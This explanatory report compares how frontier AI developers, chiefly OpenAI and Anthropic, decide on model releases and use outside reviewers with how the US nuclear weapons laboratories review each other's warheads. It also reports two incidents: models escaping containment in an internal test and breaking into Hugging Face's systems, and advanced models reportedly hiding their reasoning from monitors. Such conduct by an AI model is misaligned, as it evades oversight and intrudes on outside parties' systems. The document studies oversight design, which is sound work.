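# Giving independent reviewers standing to dissent on frontier AI model releases

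## Who decides on a model release, and what standing to dissent means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and each largely decides for itself when its staff, customers and the public may use a new one. The models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and they sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. Developers have therefore begun to let outside reviewers, meaning people or organisations they do not employ, examine the models and the evidence about their safety. The developer usually still decides what a reviewer can see and publish, and whether anyone has to answer an objection.

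The two US laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have long assessed each other's warheads. Under their rules, the criticism reaches the people who decide about the weapons, so they are a useful comparison for anyone designing a reviewer's role at an AI company.

### The stages of release

AI models are released in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in isolated computing environments with no internet connection. Internal deployment begins when employees use it for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document. External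 deployment makes the model available to individuals and organisations at large. A limited release can come before or alongside the public one. OpenAI offers some of its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities only to vetted defenders and researchers.

A release decision is any decision to let more people use a model, including the decision to move it from the research environment to staff use. These early stages matter even when no public launch follows. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models escaped containment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A reviewer brought in only before public launches would not have seen that model.

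### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

Both companies start from a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it looks for and says what it will do if it finds them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development as well. OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

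OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee has the authority to delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Since November 2026 the company has also described a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, though according to 日本時事新聞 the advisory group only "may" check those decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so the wording could change again.

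In a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk, after safeguards, exceeds acceptable levels. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This record gives critics something definite to dispute, but OpenAI sets the acceptable level and promises only that it "may solicit" the views of outside experts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI describes a more demanding document, the safety case, as an aspiration. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

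Anthropic's process centres on a risk report, a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, the company publishes one every three to six months. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the chapter on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, any of which a reviewer can dispute. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

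Company experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Everything then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to deploy. They are required to send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects members of the board, only after they have approved the report.

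Anthropic may want to go ahead partly because other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway, reasoning it calls a marginal risk analysis. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy doesn't require the board's approval in any other case. Directors can still overrule the chief executive, but they have to do so on their own initiative.

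Timing also puts critics at a disadvantage. Risk reports cover models that the public already uses, along with some internal ones, and don't accompany individual releases, so anyone who objects to a report is often arguing about a model that is already out. Anthropic does publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, but its terms for outside review apply only to the risk reports.

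Anthropic's commitments have also changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since the rewrite of February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors with a highly capable model. Under the old rule, a dissenter could simply point to a missing safeguard. Now a dissenter will often have to argue that two executives misjudged whether the benefits justify the risks, which is much harder to settle.

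### What twelve frameworks leave open

Most developers have committed to less than Anthropic has. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, the median was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve would score 75%, the widest gap in any part of the study. The governance practices that most companies lack therefore seem to exist already at other companies.

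Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Independent checks were scarce. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The benchmark follows an earlier paper led by one of the study's authors, so another group might have weighted things differently. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework. The point about vetoes depends least on the weighting, since a reader can check whether the text names a decision-maker.

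### Doubts among staff

Many of the people who know the evidence best work for the developers. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. According to more than two dozen sources who described the internal debates, the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

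An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow more security work.

Mills's sources are anonymous and the article gives no count, so "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. But Anthropic's reply is correct on the point that matters most for reviewers. A model used only inside the company still has wide access to its systems, and an outside check tied to public launches would miss it.

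Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay in which he writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The pause was voluntary, and under the scaling policy Amodei is also one of the two people who approve deployments.

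Anthropic's staff have a formal channel for reporting suspected breaches of the scaling policy, anonymously if they like, and to more than one possible recipient. Anthropic commits to investigating each report, updating the board every quarter and protecting the reporter from retaliation. But the channel only covers breaches. An employee who agrees that colleagues followed the policy but still thinks the model is too dangerous has to rely on the round of internal comments on the risk report. Those comments reach the board and the Trust, but nobody has to reply to them.

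### What standing consists of

Anyone can object to a release, but standing to dissent means a reviewer is guaranteed the ability to object, be heard by someone who can act, get an answer, and keep the role afterwards. It has six parts, and Anthropic's published terms for outside reviewers include only some of them. The company must commission an outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for one.

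A reviewer first needs access to evidence. Anthropic gives its reviewers the full risk report, minus only what it must withhold for legal reasons, and expects to spend some time on their questions. This gives them the company's written case, but the policy does not promise them access to the models or the raw test results. An embedded reviewer, who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, can in principle see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot of this kind.

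The objection then has to be recorded in the reviewer's own words, so that nobody can later say the problem never came up. Anthropic does this well by asking reviewers to state their disagreements and reasons in a public written report.

A reviewer's reporting line, meaning the person or body that receives the findings and to whom the reviewer answers, should lead to someone above the author of the assessment. A record is of little use if only the person it criticises receives it. Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, under a rule it added in April 2026. But the reviewers' verdict can arrive weeks after executives have approved the report, because reviewers receive it within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it is trying to move towards a process in which this review comes before the board's.

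Then there is the required answer, and here the policy is silent. Anthropic can publish a reviewer's criticism, thank the reviewer and carry on.

A reviewer's freedom to publish depends on their contract with the developer. The contract may give the developer a right to redact non-public information from the reviewer's text, or a veto over publishing it. Anthropic requires its reviewers not to disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but otherwise leaves them free to publish, including about the company's conduct during the review. Anthropic's policy has no rule for who decides when the company and a reviewer disagree about what is confidential.

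The last part is security of tenure, which means a reviewer must be able to object without losing the job for it. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and avoids teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. But it sets no fixed term and has no rule against dropping a critic from the next review. Rotation, a limit on how long the same person or firm may review the same organisation, also ends a reviewer's role, but on a date known in advance. Internal assessors can be just as exposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

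### From advice to veto

How well a reviewer's right to speak is protected is a separate question from how much power it carries. Advice is the weakest form, because the decision-maker may ignore it. The outside experts whom OpenAI may consult can only advise, and formally the same is true of its own Safety Advisory Group, since the leadership can reject its recommendations. Recorded dissent is stronger. The decision-maker can still go ahead, but the objection is on file or public, so anyone can look it up if things go wrong. Anthropic's outside reviewers can dissent on the record, though sometimes late.

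A power of delay pauses a release until someone answers the objection or a set period ends. Neither company's framework gives that power to an outside reviewer. A veto blocks the release entirely. Anthropic's policy comes closest to a veto by requiring approval from the board and the Trust when the case relies on marginal risk.

Giving a reviewer more power is not obviously better, because a developer that must obey its reviewer has a reason to pick a lenient one. A veto also requires the reviewer to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, and people who are good at testing models have no special skill at that. If the reviewer can only advise, the developer can ignore the advice without consequence. The power to delay a release falls between the two. Delays cost the developer money, so the rule would have to specify who can trigger one and how long it can last. None of these powers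 makes up for missing evidence. A published objection from a reviewer who has read everything is probably worth more than a veto from one who sees only what the developer selects.

### Two meanings of "red team"

In AI, a red team attacks a model to find faults, typically by looking for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated system for this and compared it with its bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Such work produces a list of faults to fix. At the weapons laboratories, a red team is a group of experts whose job is to challenge the reasoning behind the laboratory's own assessment. A model can go through months of red-teaming in the AI sense without anyone questioning the argument for releasing it.

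## How the two US weapons laboratories review each other's work

The law has required red teams at the weapons laboratories only since 2003. During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore mostly checked each other by competing for the same work, and they found out who was right by detonating the weapons in tests.

### Rivalry and nuclear tests, 1952 to 1992

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, opened in 1943 and built the first atomic bombs. The US government added a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), which Congress ordered, gives several reasons for adding it. Competition was expected to produce better and more varied designs, and it reduced the risk that designers working in one place would share the same blind spots. The physicist Edward Teller and others also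 thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Livermore's task was to pursue designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. Its first few, tested in 1953 and 1954, failed, but its designs began to succeed by 1955. The habit of trying new approaches gave Livermore its own technical culture.

Both laboratories design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. A third laboratory, Sandia, is responsible for the other parts, including the radar and the system that arms and fires the weapon. Sandia can test much more of its work without a nuclear explosion than the other two can.

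During the Cold War the two design laboratories held more than 50 formal competitions, which ran from paper designs to building and testing a prototype. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, usually after a failed test. There was less need for these reviews because the laboratories could check their designs with nuclear tests, of which the United States carried out more than 1,000 between 1945 and 1992. Some results were strikingly different from the best predictions, so the experts' confidence alone would not have been a reliable guide.

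The last US nuclear test took place on September 23, 1992, according to *Developing the Annual Assessment* by Wallace (2018), who has served as director of Los Alamos. In 2025 President Trump directed the government to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of the missiles and aircraft that carry the weapons. In a more recent underground experiment, the United States used conventional explosives to imitate a nuclear blast (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

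Since US nuclear testing ended in 1992, the laboratories have had to judge ageing warheads from inspections, smaller experiments and computer simulations. The National Academies call a nuclear test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'", and without tests human reviewers have much more to do. No computer model of a nuclear explosion is complete, so a wrong assumption could go unnoticed for years inside one laboratory. But the two laboratories use different computer codes and even different equations for how plutonium behaves under pressure. When teams with different methods get similar results, both laboratories tend to trust them. If the results differ, the teams look for the reason and usually learn something about their models.

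This mutual review works as long as the two laboratories don't make the same mistakes. Both check their models against data from past nuclear tests, so they are not completely independent, and agreement between them can't rule out a shared error.

Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews of weapons systems or weapons science a year, and about half of them involve only its own staff. The annual assessment accounts for very few of the 800, but it is the one for which Congress has specified who the critics are and where their findings go.

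### How the annual assessment began

In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a treaty banning nuclear tests. He attached a condition, which Shalles (2020) describes in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, an account written at Los Alamos. If the Secretaries of Defense and Energy reported that they could no longer certify a high level of confidence in a weapon critical to the US deterrent, the President, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing. The laboratory directors were among the people who would advise the secretaries. Clinton ordered a yearly report on the weapons at the same time, and the people who write it have had to state ever since whether any weapon needs a nuclear test.

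The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the testing moratorium and the yearly report continued. Congress made the report a legal requirement in the defence act for fiscal year 2003 and added the red teams. In 2008 the directors of the two design laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that oversees the laboratories, agreed that each laboratory would also set up teams to assess the other's warheads. Congress authorised these teams in 2009. Their legal name is dual validation teams, but the laboratories call them independent nuclear weapons assessment teams. The National Academies thought the directors' personal involvement in starting the teams helped, because it showed staff that their own leaders wanted a second opinion.

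The director's letter grew longer as the process expanded. Several early letters were unclassified and only a few pages long, according to Mason (2021), who wrote *The state of the nuclear stockpile* as director of Los Alamos. The law now requires the secretaries and the President to forward the letters in classified form only, so outsiders know far more about the rules than about what the critics have written.

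### One assessment year at Los Alamos

The cycle starts in January, when the NNSA sends the director a schedule and a list of what the technical reports must contain. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by Congress's audit office, adds that the NNSA tells the laboratories not to use these reports to campaign for particular upgrades or facilities.

Los Alamos and Sandia staff draft a report on each weapon they share responsibility for: the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads. They summarise existing findings from inspections, flight tests, simulations and safety studies, compare them with the military's requirements, and state whether the weapon needs a nuclear test. They do no new experiments or calculations for these reports. Los Alamos managers review the first major draft in mid-March. Livermore, Sandia, the NNSA and the joint military and civilian group for each weapon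 comment on the second in late April. The deputy directors get the last draft in early July, and the laboratories issue the final report in late July.

A central part of the technical case is a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The designers list the factors most critical to a weapon's performance. For each factor, they estimate a margin *M*, which is how far the factor is from the point where the weapon would not work as designed, and the uncertainty *U* in that margin. The National Academies express the resulting confidence as the ratio *Q* = *M*/*U*.

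Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one stage of a weapon needs 10 units of energy to work and the designers expect it to get 14. The margin is 4. If the uncertainty is 2, *Q* (the margin divided by the uncertainty) is 2, and the designers can be confident that the stage will work. If a critic shows that the uncertainty is really 5, *Q* falls to 0.8 and they can no longer be confident, even though the expected energy is still 14. The method relies heavily on expert judgement, so a second team with its own models has plenty to dispute.

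In February, the director charters the red team, which includes weapons experts from Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore. Its members read the draft reports, interview programme managers and staff, and take part in briefings to the director. They present their conclusions to the managers and the director, and they submit a written report in August.

GAO looked at the 2005 and 2006 cycles and interviewed officials at each laboratory. The officials said red-team members could talk to employees without telling management in advance. Some members were retired employees, which the officials thought made them more independent. The red teams had no budgets of their own and no resources to run experiments or gather data, so they could question the numbers in a report but not produce alternatives.

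Livermore's four assessment teams, one for each Los Alamos weapon, produce their own numbers. They concentrate on nuclear performance, though they may also look at materials, chemistry or engineering. Each team gives a preliminary report to the Los Alamos technical staff in April and to the deputy director for weapons in July. It briefs the director in August and delivers a written report in December. The April report lets the designers correct misunderstandings, and it also gives them about four months to prepare a defence before the director hears the criticism.

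The Los Alamos director signs the annual assessment letter by September 30. By then the programme managers, the red team and the four Livermore teams have all given their briefings, and the director may have asked for extra technical reviews. But Livermore's written reports don't arrive for at least another two months. A Livermore team's influence on that year's letter therefore depends heavily on its August briefing, and anything it works out in the autumn probably has to wait for the next year's letter. By law, directors have until December 1 to sign, so the Los Alamos director could wait for the written reports if Livermore finished them a few weeks sooner.

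The letter goes to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and to the head of the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their departments. The council drafts a report for the secretaries to sign, attaches the letters and sends the package to the President by February 1. The President forwards it to Congress by March 15. GAO put the cycle at about 14 months, which would be far too slow in an emergency. Officials said that if a weapon developed a problem that only a nuclear test could resolve, they would notify the secretaries, the President and Congress immediately, outside the annual process.

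### What the law gives the critics

The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, now section 6117 of title 10. Older documents cite them as 50 U.S.C. 2525. Congress moved them in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The terms for both kinds of team did not change.

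Each laboratory's red team must include experts from both of the other laboratories. The team must review the laboratory's assessments and any findings by the independent assessment teams, "subject such matters to challenge", and submit the results to the head of the laboratory. The section doesn't specify how many outsiders a red team needs, who chooses them or how long they serve. At Los Alamos, the director charters the team that criticises the laboratory's work.

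Members of an independent assessment team must come from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. Congress gave them much more to work with:

- access to all inspection data and underground test data, for every weapon in the stockpile and not only the one under review
- a duty to use all the relevant data in calculations of their own
- a duty to pursue their own experiments.

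Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the government's stockpile plan to include ways to give each laboratory full access to all weapons data, so that the laboratories can review each other rigorously. With that access, a Livermore team that doubts a result can check its model against any relevant past test, whichever laboratory ran it.

The law requires the head of each laboratory to use red teams ("shall") but only permits the NNSA to establish independent assessment teams ("may"). The agency could therefore stop using the independent teams, the best-equipped critics in the system, without breaking the law. The director of the laboratory under review also specifies which issues the independent team will assess, according to the National Academies. A director could leave out an awkward question, although the red team might notice.

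The law also requires a fuller response to a red team than to the independent teams. The director's letter, which goes to the secretaries, the President and Congress, must include a concise summary of the red team's findings and recommendations, "together with a discussion" of them. For the independent teams, the letter needs only a concise summary of their results. In practice, the laboratory's own designers write a response to the independent team, and the director considers both the team's results and the response, but that exchange can stay inside the laboratory.

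Directors don't have to accept any criticism or fix anything in response, but they must disclose in the same letter anything that harms their own ability to assess the weapons accurately. The critics can't delay or veto a decision, and they usually assess weapons that are already in service.

The National Academies saw an advantage in keeping the independent teams' findings for the director's use. Because no funding decision depends directly on the findings, the technical exchanges are much more likely to be constructive. Some current and former directors said the process succeeded because neither laboratory wins or loses. The directors have an interest in saying so, but their explanation is plausible. A designer who expects a bad review to cost the laboratory money has good reason to withhold data.

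### Letters that nobody may change

The secretaries must send each director's letter to the President "without change", though they can add comments and conclusions. The President can add more before forwarding everything to Congress, but may not edit the letter either. GAO reports that the final package contains unaltered copies of the letters, and Wallace writes that nobody can change the specifics once the letter leaves Los Alamos.

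A 2013 amendment, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code, requires the directors to brief the congressional defence committees by March 30 if the President has not passed the letters on to Congress by the March 15 deadline. It also moved the secretaries' deadline from March 1 to February 1.

But these guarantees apply to the director's letter. The law doesn't require anyone to send the critics' own reports beyond the director. A Los Alamos official told GAO that the laboratory shared its red team's findings with the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs with more of their staff. A director could soften a criticism in the summary. This section of the law gives the critics no right to read the letter before it goes out or to attach their own statement.

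The council's summary makes it easier for senior readers to see disagreements between the officials who write the letters. In March 2006, for example, the council pointed out in its summary that the Los Alamos and Livermore directors disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate. Some NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that this summary was worth the more than five months it took, but congressional staff and a former White House official told GAO they found it useful for spotting issues and comparing conclusions from year to year.

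### Protection for the directors

The separate protection, *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability* (10 U.S.C. 6126, formerly 50 U.S.C. 2538), bars anyone, including the President's representatives, from constraining a laboratory director who presents professional views to the President, the National Security Council or Congress, or from taking action against the director for doing so. It covers views on the safety, security, reliability or credibility of the weapons, and on the facilities and skills that support them, but it does not affect the ordinary budget process. Heads of the weapons production plants and members of the Nuclear Weapons Council have the same protection.

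An earlier version in the U.S. Code bound only representatives of the President. Congress replaced it in the defence act for fiscal year 2013, and the current wording also covers people such as a director's superiors at the company that runs the laboratory.

The protection also covers a director's views about the other laboratory's weapons. Suppose a Livermore team found a serious fault in a Los Alamos warhead and the Los Alamos director played it down. The Livermore director could take the matter to Congress, and nobody could lawfully stop or punish them for it. The team members have no such protection under this section, so they would first have to persuade their own director. The section also sets no penalty for breaking the rule and states no remedy for a director who is punished for speaking up.

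### Strategic Command's parallel assessment

US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for using strategic nuclear weapons, makes a separate assessment every year. Its commander must send a letter to the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Weapons Council by December 1, and the secretaries have to forward it unchanged along with the laboratories' letters.

The commander relies largely on an advisory team of weapons experts. According to GAO, most are retired from the laboratories or the armed forces, or have worked at major defence contractors. In June the team holds a conference of about a week, at which the laboratories, the armed services and the NNSA brief it on topics it set in advance. The team then reports how confident it is in each weapon, whether it thinks a nuclear test is warranted, and where it disagrees with the laboratories or the NNSA. The commander's letter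 states whether confidence in each weapon's reliability has risen, fallen or stayed the same. It must also discuss what other weapons or measures could do the job if one type proves deficient.

This gives the process a critic with no design to defend. The commander may have to depend on these weapons, so has a strong reason to want to hear about faults. But the review is shallower than Livermore's, and the advisers work mainly from briefings by the organisations they are assessing. The National Academies judged that the review lacks the technical depth of a true peer review. Members of the Academies' committee who had been involved in the review thought it very valuable, but they were partly judging their own work.

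### Sandia's internal assessors

Los Alamos and Livermore can review each other because each could do the other's job. Sandia has no US counterpart with the same breadth of expertise in non-nuclear components, so most of its reviewers have to come from its own staff. Its director still signs a yearly letter on those components in every weapon. Sandia National Laboratories' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* (2023) describes the information in the letter as subject to internal and external peer review.

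Sandia set up a full-time assessment group in the 1980s that reported to the laboratory's director and deputy director. In the 1990s it also had its New Mexico and California sites check each other. At the time of the National Academies' study, its Independent Surety Assessment team assessed the safety, security and reliability of Sandia's parts of the weapons. Technical experts joined the team from elsewhere in the laboratory for up to three years. They worked in a separate part of the organisation from the projects they reviewed and reported to the director. The team had no members from outside Sandia.

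The three-year limit is the only fixed term for reviewers that the National Academies describe. It brings in people with recent technical experience and prevents the same few assessors from staying in the role indefinitely. But an assessor who expects to return to a design group soon may hesitate to criticise its managers. The limit also applies only to individuals. This team always comes from Sandia, and the independent teams for Los Alamos's warheads always come from Livermore. Only two laboratories can design a nuclear explosive package, so the government has no third one to rotate in.

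The features of the system that matter most for reviewers elsewhere are how its reviewers rotate, what they can access, whom they report to and how they are protected.

| Reviewer | Rotation | Access | Reporting line | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | No limit in the law; Los Alamos charters its team each year | Draft reports and staff interviews, without notice to managers; no resources for experiments | Laboratory director, who must summarise and discuss the findings in the annual assessment letter | Members not covered by the directors' protection; some are retired |
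| Independent assessment team | No limit in the law; always from the other design laboratory | All inspection and underground test data; own calculations and experiments | Director of the laboratory under review, who must summarise the results in the letter | Members not covered, but they work for another laboratory and their own director is covered |
| Sandia's internal team | Up to three years per person | Works inside Sandia, separately from the projects it reviews | Sandia's director | Members not covered |
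| Strategic Command's advisory team | No limit in the law | Briefings from the laboratories, the armed services and the NNSA | Commander of Strategic Command, who writes a separate letter | Members not covered, but many are retired; the commander is covered as a council member |

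## What the laboratory reviews changed, and where their independence was weak

The public evidence only partly supports the main argument for having two design laboratories assess each other's weapons, which is that each keeps the other honest. Reviewers with unfamiliar methods or backgrounds have caught real errors, but the best-documented objections became public through Congress and the press rather than the annual assessment. Nobody without a security clearance can count the errors that reviewers missed.

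### The National Academies' verdict

The fullest public evaluation of the reviews is the 2015 study by the National Academies. Its committee had 14 members, all with security clearances, and met at each of the three laboratories. The committee sent its questions in advance but relied on each laboratory to choose the speakers, and senior managers from all three laboratories attended all of these meetings. A designer who thought the reviews were a formality would probably have had to say so in front of those managers.

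The estimate of about 800 reviews a year per laboratory came from the laboratories, which counted differently. Two included work on foreign weapons and nuclear forensics, while the third did not. The total covers both casual consultations with colleagues and closely managed reviews of high-stakes work, along with everything in between. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter of the reviews bring in someone from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and another quarter bring in experts from outside it. The National Academies found that, except for the biggest reviews, neither design laboratory had written guidance on when to hold a review, who should take part or what to do about the findings.

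The committee still judged the reviews generally "healthy and robust". It especially valued the independent assessment teams, which it believed had increased confidence in the weapons. The teams also prepare each laboratory to help if the other's warhead develops a fault, because it has already built its own model of that warhead.

Yet the committee found few cases in which a review led to a major change in direction. It gave two explanations: the designers usually get things right, and they catch many of their own mistakes while preparing to face expert critics. The second effect could be large and would barely show in the record. The committee also looked for problems the reviewers had missed and found no clear example.

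At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in January 2016, published as *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), Paul Peercy, co-chair of the study committee, said that its members were unanimous but that some outside reviewers did not fully support the report's conclusions. His co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, thought the final text had accommodated all the reviewers' comments. The Academies keep such comments confidential, so Congress could not read them. The disagreement Peercy described was mostly about designing new weapons, not about the quality of the laboratory reviews. A congressman later asked in writing whether any members of the study committee had contracts with the design laboratories. The co-chairs described the Academies' vetting process but did not answer yes or no.

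### Errors that outsiders caught

The National Academies gives the clearest example of a review catching an error. A reviewer from the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found a mathematical error in the safety signal of a system that arms and fires a warhead. Sandia's own reviewers had missed it. The US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

An outsider also helped with a longer dispute over how plutonium ages. The pit, the plutonium core that starts a warhead's explosion, changes slowly because it is radioactive. In 1999 the Energy Department's best estimate of a pit's useful life was 45 to 60 years. That year a panel created by Congress, whose members included former directors of both design laboratories, warned that nobody had hard evidence about plutonium that old. Its *FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999) urged the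 government to start planning a new pit factory at once.

Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how worrying the ageing of the plutonium was, and both were designing experiments to find out. According to the National Academies, the method that improved their understanding came from someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience. Both laboratories adopted it. In 2006 JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government, reviewed the laboratories' new estimates. By April 2007, Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* gave the minimum lifetime as 100 years, up from 45 to 60.

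To their credit, the laboratories reported a long lifetime, even though a short one would have strengthened the argument for new plutonium facilities and new warheads. Rivalry between the two laboratories only partly explains this result. Their disagreement showed that the question was open, but they needed experiments and an outsider's idea to settle it.

The reviews did not always lead to changes. One Sandia production team did not fully address a reviewer's concern because the evidence was not solid enough to persuade it to spend the money. The Air Force and Navy have also declined changes that reviewers recommended, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. A red team has no money for experiments, so it may often struggle to produce evidence strong enough to persuade the people who would have to pay for the repair.

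### Ray Kidder and the need for nuclear tests

In March 1987 five members of the House of Representatives and Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore. They asked him to let Ray Kidder, a physicist at the laboratory, study whether the United States needed nuclear explosions to keep its weapons reliable, or whether inspections, non-nuclear tests and rebuilding old designs would be enough. Batzel agreed in April and said Kidder would have material to review. He also said George Miller, Livermore's associate director for defence systems, would write a separate report. Both reports are dated October 1987.

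Kidder's report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, concluded that the existing weapons deserved high confidence and that the country could rebuild them without test explosions. Supporters of testing often pointed to 14 designs since 1958 that had developed problems. Kidder reviewed those cases and found that they had little if any relevance to the weapons of 1987. He recommended a funded programme to prepare for a test ban.

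The laboratory's reply, *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), reached the opposite conclusion. A third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve a problem, and in three-quarters of those cases a test had revealed the problem. Two recently built warheads, the W68 and the W84, had exploded with less force than experienced designers predicted, and nobody could explain why. Miller and colleagues accepted that experienced staff could probably manage without tests for a time, but thought their judgement might decay in as little as three to five years.

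Livermore had an interest in the answer, since it ran nuclear tests and used the reply to ask for more of them. Still, its figures were a serious argument, and so was Kidder's objection to them. In the last decade of testing, nearly all of the yearly tests of stockpile weapons used newly produced units. These tests showed whether a factory had built the weapon properly but gave little evidence of how it would age.

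Later events mostly supported Kidder. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) described major successes over the previous ten years in finding and resolving significant problems without nuclear tests, and took them as a sign that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable. But the government had by then spent heavily on new experimental facilities and computers. Miller's worry about lost experience has proved more accurate than his timetable. In 2015 the National Academies expected that within a decade or so the design laboratories would have no staff with hands-on experience of weapons design or testing.

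Kidder had almost everything that standing to dissent requires. He had access to evidence, he could state his objection in his own words to people with power over the budget, and he got a detailed public answer. He also kept the role. In 1990 and 1991, members of Congress again went through Livermore's director to ask Kidder for assessments of warhead safety. By 1991 the government had a readiness programme for a test ban, though it kept testing until 1992. But Kidder's position depended on a letter from six members of Congress asking for him by name, and a colleague with the same doubts but no such letter could not have counted on the same treatment.

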